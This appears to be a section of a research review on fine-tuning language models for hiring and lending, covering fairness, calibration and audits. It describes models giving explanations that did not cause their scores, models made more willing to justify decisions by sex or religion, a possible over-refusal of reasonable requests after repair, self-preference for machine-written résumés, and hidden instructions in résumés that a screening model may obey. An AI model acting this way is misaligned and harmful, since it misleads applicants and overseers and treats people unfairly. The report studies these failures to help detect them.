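Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking whether replies are coherent before interpreting safety scores. They also suggest rewriting the safety tests in the format of the fine-tuned model's task. For a résumé screener, that would mean submitting applications that differ only in sex or ethnicity and comparing the scores, rather than making dangerous requests and checking whether the model refuses.

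### Losing even-handedness

Taraghi and colleagues also tested fairness, using 15,876 multiple-choice questions on nine traits, including age, disability and nationality. In one example, a boy and a girl stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the model has to say who is bad at maths. The only correct answer is "unknown". Another version adds facts that settle the question. For the version without those facts, the bias score is

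bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2*s* − 1)

Here *s* is the share of answers naming a person that fit the stereotype. If a model correctly answers "unknown" 60 percent of the time, and 70 percent of its other answers fit the stereotype, its bias is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. A score of zero means its guesses favour neither group.

Fairness deteriorated more clearly than safety did. When questions left out the relevant facts, a quarter of the fine-tuned models lost at least 13 percentage points of accuracy, and a quarter of those based on Llama 3 lost at least 30. Across all the questions, accuracy fell most on sexual orientation and nationality. Fairness tended to deteriorate most in the categories where the original models had been fairest. IA³ caused no significant deterioration, LoRA caused the next least, and the two prompt-based methods again caused the most.

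Lower bias did not always come with higher accuracy. When the facts were missing, Gemma's bias score improved but its accuracy fell. It guessed about people more often, though its guesses were less one-sided. A résumé can also leave out facts, and a screening model usually has no way to answer "unknown", so any guess it makes about the applicant can affect the score.

Fine-tuning can weaken fairness training even when the data does not mention people. Taraghi and colleagues trained another 96 models on coding exercises, and these also became less accurate on the fairness questions. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on code made a model better at Python but raised its score on a test of stereotypes, and that this happened with every standard method it compared for choosing training examples.

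### When acceptable training data teach unacceptable selection

In all these cases, a model loses something it learned earlier. A model can also learn an acceptable rule and apply it where it doesn't belong. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models on about 1,000 questions and answers in which selecting by sex is normal, such as choosing animals for breeding. They then asked the models questions about people, including some on fairness at work. The table gives the percentage of answers that another model judged to be seriously at odds with human values.

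| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender-equality questions, before | 0.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Gender-equality questions, after | 34.4 | 29.2 | 43.6 | 51.1 |
| General test of harmful attitudes, after | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Someone checking the training data for offensive content would have found almost nothing to remove, and the general test would have missed the problem afterwards.

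Bakman and colleagues attribute this to the model representing the two kinds of question in similar ways. If a layer multiplies its input *h* by weights *W*, and training changes those weights by Δ*W*, the output changes by *h*Δ*W*. Similar inputs therefore get similar changes, even if one question is about cattle and the other is about coworkers. To test this, the researchers made the internal representations of the training questions less like those of the test questions during fine-tuning. The unwanted answers became much less common in most settings, and the models still learned the training task.

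The effect was this large partly because the researchers had another model write the training and test questions in matching pairs. In a parallel experiment on privacy, rewording the test questions weakened the effect but didn't remove it.

They found the same problem with existing data, in a test closer to hiring. They picked 391 questions from the Dolly dataset that involve choosing between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want to risk a flat tyre. The matching test questions were about groups of people. One asked which applicants to avoid so as not to hire an unreliable employee, and the options included older, disabled and immigrant applicants. Fine-tuning on the 391 questions increased unacceptable answers more than fine-tuning on 391 random Dolly questions did.

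Lending data could cause similar problems. For example, a model might correctly learn from a car lender's records that older vehicles are worse security for a loan. It is an open question whether the model would then also score older borrowers lower, but the lender could easily test this by changing only the borrower's age.

### A model fine-tuned on loan decisions

None of the experiments described so far used hiring or credit decisions as training data. In a separate case study, Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to assist with credit-risk work. They tested the model before and after fine-tuning on ordinary harmful requests and on prompts designed to draw out unfair lending. They also counted the answers that used a protected trait, such as sex or religion, to justify a decision. The last two rows show two successive attempts to repair the model.

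| | Refused harmful requests | Refused unfair-lending prompts | Cited a protected trait | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.5% | 8.3% | 66.7% | 0.341 |
| After fine-tuning | 87.5% | 0% | 95.8% | 0.524 |
| After adjusting the weights | 93.5% | 4.2% | 91.7% | 0.616 |
| After also steering the model | 97.5% | 8.3% | 83.3% | 0.622 |

The model became better at its task and lost only four points on the general safety test, but the share of answers that cited a protected trait rose by 29 points. A lender that looked only at task performance and the general safety score would probably have approved it.

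This is the most relevant result available, but the test was probably very small. Every percentage in the two middle columns is a multiple of 1/24, which suggests that there were 24 prompts. If so, refusals fell from two to none, which could easily be chance, and answers citing a protected trait rose from 16 to 23, which is harder to attribute to chance. The prompts were also meant to provoke unfair answers, so the figures don't show how often the model would misuse a trait in an ordinary application. Two thirds of the answers already cited a protected trait before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning made an existing weakness worse.

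Seth and colleagues tested their model before and after fine-tuning, which Feng and colleagues did not do for their credit model, CALM. But the comparison covers the reasons the model gave, not its approval rates for different groups.

### What a screener can lose

How much these losses matter depends on what the adapted system produces. If it only takes in a résumé and returns a number, it can't give anyone dangerous instructions, so losing the ability to refuse such requests does little harm. Refusals matter more if staff can add their own instructions. A recruiter might tell the system to prefer applicants under 35, and a model that always complies removes one possible obstacle to age discrimination. That obstacle was already weak in the lending case, where the original model refused only 8.3 percent of the unfair prompts.

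If fine-tuning weakens a model's earlier training, a system that writes text can do more kinds of harm than one that only outputs a score. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to return both a loan decision and a short message justifying it to the loan officer. If such a model has lost its earlier training, its message could repeat a stereotype or give an applicant's religion as a reason for refusal. If a firm also uses the model to answer applicants' questions, it could give abusive or dangerous replies. A loss of even-handedness matters for both kinds of system, and it is harder to notice when the output is only a score.

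In its mortgage audit, *Hidden in the Reasons* found that a model adapted to financial text did not automatically avoid disparities. Another model, Mistral, showed almost no difference in its decisions, but it gave applicants from neighbourhoods with large minority populations more reasons for denial, and different ones. Both models were prompted to make the decisions, not fine-tuned on them.

### Repairing the model, and what repair leaves undone

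One cheap repair is *task arithmetic*. The firm takes a model that has had extra safety training, subtracts the weights it had before that training, and adds a multiple of the difference to its own fine-tuned model:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + α × (weights after safety training − weights before)

This takes seconds, but the result depends on α. In a medical case study by Seth and colleagues, fine-tuning reduced a model's refusal rate on one test from 87.0 to 57.5 percent. A carefully chosen α of 0.2 raised it to 72.0 percent and left medical knowledge almost unchanged. In a separate run at full strength, the refusal rate fell to 13.5 percent and the medical score fell from about 51 to 21 percent.

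Methods that required more computation often restored more refusals. Llama 3.2 3B refused 78.1 percent of harmful requests as released, but only 13.6 percent after training on code. Task arithmetic raised the rate to 68.0 percent. Repeating the fine-tuning with a method that limits conflict with the safety training raised it to 89.0 percent, and training the finished model against harmful answers raised it to 99.1 percent. The last two rates are higher than the original. That may be an improvement, or the models may also be refusing reasonable requests, which can't be determined from the refusal rate on harmful requests alone.

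Safety repairs can also undo the fine-tuning. SafeLoRA adjusts a LoRA update to fit better with the changes that made the model safe. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on school maths, the safest version reduced harmful answers from 6.9 to 2.5 percent, but accuracy fell from 68.5 to 49.7 percent. For Qwen3-4B on the same task, both safety and accuracy improved. A lender would have to try the repair on its own model and check whether the credit scores still worked.

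Another approach is to add safety examples to the fine-tuning data. In Paramkusham's experiments, this raised the share of harmful requests that the safety-trained models fulfilled by 9.6 percentage points on average. Bakman and colleagues found that the choice of examples matters more than the number. In their privacy experiment, adding up to 4,000 general safety examples, four times the size of the original training set, did not reliably help, but 50 examples of correct answers to privacy questions largely solved the problem. For a screener, the equivalent would be examples of fair decisions about applicants, but it is hard to know in advance which situations to cover.

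A firm can also select its training examples to limit side effects. *SAFE-DRIFT* did this for medical exam questions and preserved more of the model's earlier behaviour, but with some loss of accuracy. Selection couldn't avoid this trade-off because most of the examples that improved the exam results also affected the model's other behaviour.

Written instructions are the easiest remedy to apply, but they are unreliable. Bakman and colleagues told their fine-tuned models to distinguish carefully between contexts, which helped a little with privacy but sometimes made other answers worse. Showing the models correct examples in the prompt worked much better, except for Llama 3 8B on gender equality. In the mortgage audit, anti-bias instructions sometimes widened the disparities. They also made the models more likely to list "Other" as the reason for denying applicants from minority neighbourhoods,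 a reason that is hard to contest.

Most repair methods aim to restore refusals. For example, *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that transfers the internal pattern associated with refusing from the base model to fine-tuned medical, legal and financial models. Such a repair could stop a credit assistant from helping with fraud, but there is little reason to expect it to equalise the scores of two similar applicants.

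In the lending case, restoring the model's refusals of harmful requests did not restore its fairness. Seth and colleagues adjusted the model's weights and then steered it, which means altering its internal calculations as it runs. The model then refused 97.5 percent of ordinary harmful requests, more than before fine-tuning. Yet 83.3 percent of its answers to unfair-lending prompts still cited a protected trait, compared with 66.7 percent before fine-tuning.

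## Wrong scores and unfaithful explanations

A credit model can reject people who would have repaid, even if it treats women and men alike and refuses every harmful request. These mistakes can harm applicants in any group, so comparing groups may not reveal them.

### Less accurate than older methods

Lenders already have good tools for scoring applicants. Besides logistic regression, many use decision trees, which sort applicants with a series of yes/no questions, such as whether their income is below $30,000. A random forest averages the predictions of many trees. Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) found that random forests and boosted trees consistently predicted defaults better than logistic regression.

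Language models do worse than these methods on the same data. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) prompted three models with 7 to 9 billion weights to estimate the probability that LendingClub borrowers would repay, giving them 21 details about each loan and no solved examples. *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026) gave 12 solved examples to a much newer model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and asked it to assess 2,000 credit card customers.

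*V4FinBench* (2026) tests a fine-tuned model, but on companies instead of consumers. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict severe financial distress among firms in four Central European countries, using QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the base model to save memory. The table shows how well each model ranked borrowers or firms by risk, measured by AUC (0.5 is no better than guessing).

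| | Language model | Logistic regression | Tree-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlMarri and colleagues, personal loans | 0.61 to 0.67 (prompted) | – | 0.73 |
| Datta and Prahallad, credit cards | 0.72 (prompted) | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| *V4FinBench*, distress in the same year | 0.83 (fine-tuned) | – | 0.995 |
| *V4FinBench*, one year ahead | 0.57 (fine-tuned) | – | 0.94 |
| *V4FinBench*, five years ahead | 0.55 (fine-tuned) | – | 0.81 |

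In AlMarri and colleagues' study, the prompted language models were at a disadvantage because they had learned from no loans, while the tree-based model had learned from about 317,000. The language model in *V4FinBench* didn't have this disadvantage, because it trained on the same records as the tree-based model. In the same-year task, the label depended mainly on whether three financial ratios were below fixed limits. The tree-based model learned this rule almost perfectly, but the language model didn't.

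However, the fine-tuned model trained on only 16,000 records for each task, and only about 30 to 60 of them were distressed firms if the proportion matched the full dataset. A consumer lender would have far more defaults to train on, and Llama 3 8B is an old model. But the result fits the other evidence on fine-tuned models. CALM trailed specialised credit models by a wide margin, and on German Credit, Arzaghi and colleagues' fine-tuned models were right at most 68 percent of the time, compared with 73.8 percent for logistic regression.

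Lower accuracy can mean more refusals for reliable borrowers. Of the 2,000 customers in Datta and Prahallad's study, 442 defaulted. Their reported rates imply that Claude flagged about 398 customers as likely defaulters, 209 of them correctly, while the random forest flagged about 247, 165 of them correctly. Claude caught 44 more defaulters, but it also wrongly flagged 189 reliable customers, compared with 82 for the random forest.

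A lender can catch more defaulters without a language model. When Datta and Prahallad trained the random forest with extra copies of the defaulters' records, it caught 56 percent of defaulters in a larger test, compared with Claude's 47 percent. Putting the forest's estimate into Claude's prompt raised Claude's AUC to 0.78, but giving the forest Claude's answers changed nothing, so the language model apparently added nothing useful on tables of numbers.

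A language model might add something if it also received text that the random forest can't use, as Datta and Prahallad point out. This is the best argument for language models in credit scoring, but none of these comparisons tests it. Their ability to read text is also the main reason to use them for résumés, where the scores are harder to check.

### Good rankings with the wrong probabilities

AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a lender halved every estimated risk, the AUC would stay the same, but the lender would charge too little interest and lose money. A model is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcome happens. For example, about 10 percent of borrowers with an estimated risk of 10 percent should default.

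Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $10,000 and loses the whole amount whenever a borrower defaults. If the probability of default is *p*, the charge *c* that just covers the expected losses satisfies (1 − *p*)(10,000 + *c*) = 10,000, so

*c* = 10,000 × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The table applies this to three equally large groups of borrowers.

| | Safe | Average | Risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk of default | 2% | 8% | 20% |
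| Model's estimate | 5% | 8% | 17% |
| Charge that covers the true risk | $204 | $870 | $2,500 |
| Charge based on the estimate | $526 | $870 | $2,048 |
| Lender's average gain or loss per loan | +$316 | $0 | −$361 |

The model's ranking of the groups and its average estimate of 10 percent are both correct. Yet each safe borrower pays $322 too much, and the lender loses an average of $361 on each risky loan. A competitor with better estimates could charge the safe borrowers less, which would leave the first lender with the loans that lose money.

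The lender can detect the problem by calculating the *expected calibration error*. It sorts borrowers into bands by estimated risk, finds the gap between the estimated and actual default rates in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of borrowers in each band. Here that gives (3 + 0 + 3) / 3 = 2 percentage points. The lender can then adjust the scale of the scores to match past defaults, which doesn't change the ranking. But this works only for the kinds of people it has lent to before.

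A language model can estimate risk by writing a number, as in AlMarri and colleagues' study, or the estimate can be taken from the probability it assigns to the word "yes", as in *V4FinBench*. Neither estimate necessarily matches the real risk. *CredWise* (2026) notes that research on credit models has focused on predictive performance, although users may also need to know how reliable a model's probabilities are. The three comparisons above likewise report rankings and classification errors but not calibration.

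### The same facts in a different format

In *Accept or Deny?*, Azime and colleagues found that the layout of an application affected its score, although it should not. They tested on a fifth of each of three datasets, which held records of 614 applicants from Ghana, 1,000 from Germany and 1,451 from the United States. They tried the lists, fixed sentences, web tables and natural sentences described earlier, as well as code for typeset documents, short statements such as "age is 32", and JSON, their default format, which pairs each label with a value.

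No format worked best everywhere. In Ghana, Gemma 2 9B with short statements and Llama 3 70B with natural sentences did best. In Germany, two models fine-tuned for finance did best with lists and fixed sentences. In the United States, Gemma 2 27B led in every format except natural sentences. With JSON, most of the ten models did no better than a rule that gave every applicant the same answer, and many of them gave nearly every applicant the same answer themselves.

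Solved examples raised the models' F1 scores by 4.9 to 59.6 percent of their original values. The US results improved most and the German results least. The researchers balanced the examples between men and women. Even so, with eight examples, the gap in approval rates between creditworthy men and women (the equal opportunity difference) exceeded 10 percentage points for some formats on the Ghanaian data.

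The next table shows this difference without solved examples, in percentage points. A negative number means that the model favoured women.

| | Germany | Ghana | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinMA-7B-full, fine-tuned for finance | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| FinMA-7B-NLP, fine-tuned for finance | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, after post-training | −2 | 2 | 17 |
| Llama 3 8B, pretraining only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
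| Logistic regression | −8 | 5 | −1 |
| Random guesses | 38 | −3 | 35 |

In Germany and Ghana, FinMA-7B-full had the largest gap of any language model. Azime and colleagues conclude that models fine-tuned on financial data could amplify historical gender bias, which is possible, but these figures are weak evidence for it. Random guesses can favour men only by chance, yet they produced gaps of 38 and 35 points, so a gap of 16 points in such a small test may mean very little. As in the study of CALM, the researchers didn't test the model before fine-tuning. A gap of zero isn't necessarily good either, since a model that gives everyone the same answer will always have one.

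### The order of the candidates

If a recruiter gives a model 50 résumés and asks for the best ten, the model's choices can depend on the order of the résumés. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) studied this *position bias* in general selection tasks, not hiring. As the lists grew longer, the models increasingly chose options near the top, even though the correct answers were spread evenly. With 160 options, the bias was especially strong in smaller models. Tests with reversed numbering suggested that the order of the options mattered, not their numbers. If a hiring model had the same bias, listing applicants alphabetically would favour Adams over Young.

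One remedy is to ask the model several times, listing the candidates in a different random order each time, and combine the results. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this can substantially improve rankings without any change to the model, though each repetition requires more computation. Scoring each applicant in a separate request avoids the problem, but a system that returns individual scores may still process several applicants together. Datta and Prahallad, for instance, sent Claude 20 customers per request.

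A model can also weigh qualities differently when it compares candidates side by side. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave more weight to skills, and to social and demographic details, when it ranked freelancers than when it scored them one at a time. If an employer tests a model only on single résumés and then uses it to rank a list, the test can miss this change.

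### Summaries whose tone changes with the name

Some employers may use a language model only to summarise résumés and leave the judgement to a recruiter or another model. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues examined nearly a million such summaries from four prompted models in *Bias in the Tails* (2026). They built the résumés from standard US descriptions of job tasks and gave each one eight names to signal sex and ethnicity. Each summary had three factual sentences and a fourth assessing how well the applicant suited a job.

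The facts and overall positivity of the summaries barely changed with the name. In a small share of cases, however, the fourth sentence attributed noticeably more or less initiative to the applicant. One candidate for chief executive had "the ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name, while the same candidate's strengths included "staff management" and "fiscal accountability" under a Black man's name. The summaries almost never mentioned the name itself, so hiding names from the recruiter would not remove these differences. The employer would have to remove names before the model wrote the summary.

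To see whether the wording mattered, the researchers had two models rate each applicant's fit from 1 to 10. The table shows how often an application's ratings differed by at least 2 points across the eight names. Gemma wrote the summaries.

| Material rated | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Gemma as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original résumé | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| Full summary | 5.9% | 8.3% |
| Fourth sentence only | 14.0% | 20.6% |

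When the judges rated the original résumés, some groups scored consistently higher than others. When they rated only the fourth sentence, the group averages were almost equal, but individual ratings became less stable. An employer that checked only the impact ratio could conclude that the summaries were fair, even though some applicants still passed or failed because of their names.

The name may not be the main cause of this instability. Nghiem and colleagues ran each request twice with the same name. Of the cases that changed unusually much between names, 72 to 88 percent also changed unusually much between these identical requests. An employer could therefore find most of the fragile cases by running the model twice and having a person review any inconsistent results. The practical effect may also be small, since the full summaries were about as stable as the original résumés on average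 and no human recruiters took part.

A model can also pick up its tone from the résumé. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five prompted models to write hiring recommendations for male and female versions of the same résumés. The researchers had put words such as "empathetic" in the women's versions and "decisive" in the men's. The recommendations described the women with more words for warmth and fewer for initiative, and most of this difference followed the words the researchers had added. Changing only the name, title and pronouns rarely had a significant effect on the tone.

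### Machine-written résumés and hidden instructions

Many applicants now use language models to write their résumés. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether a model favours its own writing. The researchers took 2,245 résumés that people had written before such tools became common, and had several models rewrite the opening summary from the rest of the résumé. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. The two summaries described the same person, and the researchers kept their lengths similar and varied their order.

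They measured the preference as a difference between two selection rates:

self-preference = P(selected | model's own text) − P(selected | other text)

After adjusting for the quality of the writing, the difference between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose a human-written one ranged from 67 to 82 percentage points in the main models. Because the model chose exactly one summary from each pair, a difference of 82 points means it would choose its own 91 percent of the time and an equally good human one 9 percent of the time.

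Part of this may be a general preference for machine-written text. DeepSeek-V3 also preferred its own summaries to those of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, but those two showed no consistent preference for their own text over other models'. A person who writes their own résumé is at the same disadvantage whether the model prefers its own text or machine-written text in general.

In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the same model the employer used were 23 to 60 percent more likely to reach the shortlist than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Xu and colleagues reduced the model's preference for its own writing by 17 to 63 percent by telling it to ignore who wrote the text, or by having it vote with smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing.

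They tested prompted models, which chose between summaries without seeing the full résumés. Fine-tuning on an employer's older files might not remove the preference. If those files contain no machine-written résumés, the training data has no examples that could correct it. Salman and colleagues explain the survival of associations in the same way.

Applicants can also hide instructions to the model in a résumé, where a human reader won't notice them. A language model receives the employer's instructions and the applicant's text together, and it may follow the applicant's hidden instructions. If it does, and interviews are limited, honest applicants lose interviews to those who cheated. A conventional scorecard doesn't have this weakness, because it accepts only fixed kinds of data. Fine-tuning a model to return only a score limits what hidden instructions can make it do, but they could still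 raise the score.

### Reasons that did not cause the score

A language model can write a convincing reason for any decision. An explanation is *faithful* if it names what actually produced the score. One way to measure this is SHAP, a method that divides the difference between an applicant's score and the average score among the applicant's details:

score = average score + contribution of detail 1 + contribution of detail 2 + …

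Suppose the average estimated risk is 14 percent and one applicant's is 31 percent. Heavy use of credit cards adds 11 points, recent applications for credit add 7, and low income adds 2. Low debt relative to income subtracts 3. These contributions add up to the 17-point difference, and the main reasons for refusal are the heavy use of credit cards and the recent applications.

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could report such reasons correctly in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*. They trained a logistic regression and an XGBoost model on 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 details each, then ranked the details by their contribution to each borrower's score. They first gave these rankings to three prompted language models to repeat. The language models made one mistake in 3,000 attempts, replacing "past 2 years" with "past 2 months"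 in the name of one detail.

The researchers then withheld the rankings. They gave the language models the borrower's details and the estimated risk, and asked them to name the four details that mattered most. The table shows the average percentage of correct reasons. Choosing four of the 24 details at random would average 16.7 percent.

| Scoring model | GPT-4-turbo | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
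|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no examples | 21.4 | 23.3 | 10.2 |
| XGBoost, two examples | 38.3 | 32.1 | 20.4 |
| Logistic regression, no examples | 19.9 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Logistic regression, two examples | 51.5 | 41.5 | 18.2 |

Without examples, the language models did little better than chance, and sometimes worse. None of the 2,994 lists contained all four correct reasons. The language models had no access to the scoring model's calculations, and Geng and colleagues suggest that the models relied on general ideas about what makes a borrower risky. A lender would create the same situation if it used one model to score applicants and another to write the refusal letters. It is safer to calculate the reasons first and use the language model only to put them into words.

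A model's explanation of its own scores can also be wrong. AlMarri and colleagues asked their three models whether each detail would help or hurt an application, then used SHAP to estimate the actual effects on 250 loans. The answers often matched the estimates. But Gemma 2 9B's answer was that more debt relative to income would hurt, and high levels of debt sometimes helped in its own scores. SHAP is an approximation, so it can't prove exactly how the model reached a score, but a contradiction like this is a good reason not to trust the explanation. Asking for an explanation may also affect the decision. In Tan and colleagues' résumé tests, it widened the average gap between groups.

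Lenders in some countries must by law give reasons for a refusal, and the reasons are useful only if they are true. If the lender's letter tells the applicant with a 31 percent risk that the reason was debt relative to income, they might spend a year paying off loans that weren't the problem. The recent credit applications might also have belonged to someone else with the same name, an error the applicant could correct only if the letter mentioned those applications. A false reason can also hide discrimination, because neither the applicant nor a regulator would know to look for it.

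Experiments can reveal what influences a model's scores without relying on the model's explanations. Hoffmann and colleagues created 10,800 freelancer profiles covering every combination of details such as experience, skills and daily rate, and had Gemini score each one against 16 project descriptions. Because the details varied independently, they could measure the effect of each on the 10-point score. Too little experience lowered the score by 2.25 points, and having no history on the platform lowered it by 1.2. Asking for less money than the client offered also lowered the score.

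These are averages over invented freelancers, and the effects differed somewhat between groups. For example, having no history on the platform counted against men with Arabic names slightly more than against men with European names. To find the reason for one person's rejection, an employer or lender would have to change details of that person's application, one or several at a time, and see which changes alter the decision.

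## What audits find, and why testing the base model is not enough

One rejected application rarely proves that a recruiter was biased, because the rejection nearly always has another possible explanation. In a paired-résumé audit, researchers address this problem by submitting the same application twice, changing only a signal of race, sex or age. The Becker Friedman Institute's *A Discrimination Report Card* (2024) describes the best-known example. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés. Résumés with names like Emily and Greg got 50 percent more callbacks than equivalent ones with names like Lakisha and Jamal.

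Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the test on a much larger scale. They sent over 83,000 invented applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. Each job received four pairs of applications, with a distinctively Black name on one of each pair and a distinctively white name on the other. About 24 percent of applicants heard back within 30 days, and a Black name lowered the chance by 2.1 percentage points. That is an impact ratio of about 0.92, so an auditor using the 0.8 threshold would not have flagged it. The researchers could still detect the discrimination because they had assigned the names at random, which rules out differences in qualifications as the cause.

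The average hides large differences between employers. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the callbacks that Black applicants lost. Men and women heard back equally often overall, but some firms favoured men and others favoured women. An average gap of zero can therefore include a lot of discrimination, whether employers or a language model made the decisions.

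### From recruiters to language models

In a study first published in 2024, Wilson and Caliskan tested three embedding models that other developers had adapted from a general language model for searching text, not for hiring. The researchers put 80 different names on each of 554 résumés and compared the résumés with 571 job descriptions. For each model in each of nine occupations, they checked which names were overrepresented among the closest matches. White-associated names were overrepresented in 85.1 percent of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6 percent. Men's names were overrepresented in 51.9 percent and women's in 11.1 percent. When the researchers compared Black men with white men, the white men's names were overrepresented every time.

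The 85.1 percent is the share of tests with a statistically significant preference for white names. It does not measure the size of the preference, and a significant result becomes more likely as the number of résumés grows. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same measure on four other embedding models and found uneven selection in about 4 percent of tests on single job postings, but in 31 percent when they pooled the postings for each occupation. Wilson and Caliskan had also chosen white names that were about 5.5 times as common in text as the Black men's names, to reflect the US population. The models may therefore partly have preferred familiar names, which would still disadvantage applicants with unfamiliar ones.

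Newer general models produce a different picture. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, prompted fourteen of them to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to each candidate. They drew on 6,007 real entry-level job postings and created 24,024 pairs of candidates who differed only in their names. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the white-named candidate advances, *c* the number in which only the Black-named one does, and *n* the total number of pairs, then

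gap = (*b* − *c*) / *n*

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points, almost exactly the gap Kline and colleagues found among human recruiters. Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve later models tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

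These small gaps understate how many decisions depended on the name. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3.01 points, but it gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15 percent of the total. These figures imply that it advanced only the Black-named candidate about 2,180 times and only the white-named one about 1,460 times. An employer using this model would have rejected many Black applicants who would have advanced with a white name, even though the model favoured Black applicants overall.

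Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal. This is plausible, but they didn't test it, and their panel had only one model from before the change. If they are right, the result is less reassuring for an employer that fine-tunes, because fine-tuning can weaken the effects of post-training.

*Minimal But Conditional* (2026) also found very little racial or gender bias in three current models that evaluated résumés. The researchers first confirmed that the models could recognise real differences in quality, then tried to provoke bias with weaker candidates, looser instructions and mentions of "culture fit". Bias by race and gender stayed small, but a casual prompt produced a modest preference for candidates who seemed more experienced, and one model reacted to a few explicit signals of minority status.

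### Rankings that change with a typing error

Seshadri and colleagues examined the two steps of a typical hiring process separately. An embedding model ranks résumés against a job posting, and a language model then summarises the best ones for a recruiter. They tested four embedding models and six general models that wrote summaries, none of them fine-tuned for hiring by the researchers. For the ranking, they took the résumés that had reached the top *n*, changed the name on each, and counted how many dropped out:

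exclusion = (number of top-*n* résumés that fall below *n* after the change) / *n*

When the models chose five résumés, changing the name on a chosen résumé to one associated with another race or sex removed it from the top five 46 percent of the time on average. Changing the name to another from the same group, such as one white woman's name to another, removed about as many, so the 46 percent figure does not by itself show severe discrimination. Typing errors also affected which résumés were chosen. In one model, replacing line breaks with spaces removed 73 percent of the top five.

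Much of the instability therefore has nothing to do with race or sex, though some of it does. In the same model, changing a man's name to a woman's removed a résumé from the top five 63 percent of the time, while changing a woman's name to a man's did so only 28 percent of the time. The other three models were more sensitive to changes from women's names to men's. Without the comparison within groups, an auditor could easily mistake an unstable ranking for a biased one. The employer would need to fix both problems, but in different ways.

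The summaries were more stable. The researchers compared them on tone, readability and similar features, after checking with human resources staff that these mattered. Changing the sex signalled by the name made almost no difference, but changing the race produced significant differences in up to about a fifth of the comparisons, depending on the model.

### Separating qualifications from proxies

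A paired audit reveals whether a name changes a decision, but real groups of applicants differ in more than their names. If women receive lower scores on average, the cause could be fewer years of experience, a reaction to female names, or both. Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, tried to separate these causes. They created about 60,900 artificial résumés in five occupations, using US population data so that education, experience, names and states of residence varied together realistically. They then divided the total effect of sex or race on a model's score:

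total effect = direct effect + effect through qualifications + effect through proxies

Education and work experience counted as qualifications, and name and address as proxies. Suppose men score 2 points higher than women through the direct effect and 1 point higher through proxies, but 3 points lower through qualifications. These differences add up to zero, so average scores would show no gap, even though a woman would score 3 points lower than an equally qualified man.

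Yu and colleagues tested eight general models, including some that read résumés as images, in 120 combinations of model, occupation, résumé format and trait. In six combinations, the direct and indirect effects nearly cancelled each other out. In 53, the model's scores reflected both qualifications and proxies. They found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations without a photograph revealing the applicant's sex or race. Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

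A direct effect is puzzling when the résumé doesn't state the trait, because the model can infer the trait only from other details in the text. In practice, the "direct" effect is whatever the recorded qualifications and proxies don't explain. Some of it may come from names, because the researchers had to group rare categories together to get stable estimates. They also acknowledge that nobody knows the true bias of these models, so they couldn't check whether the method measures it correctly. How the effect is divided also depends on a judgement about which details are legitimate. For example, an employer might reasonably consider an applicant's address for a job that requires living nearby.

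### Audits of mortgage decisions

The human comparison for mortgages comes from lenders' records. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) found that recorded risks, such as low credit scores, explained most of the racial gap in refusals. Risks missing from their data explained at least part of the remaining gap of 1 to 2 percentage points. *Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* associates automated underwriting with smaller racial gaps in access to loans but slightly larger gaps in loan costs.

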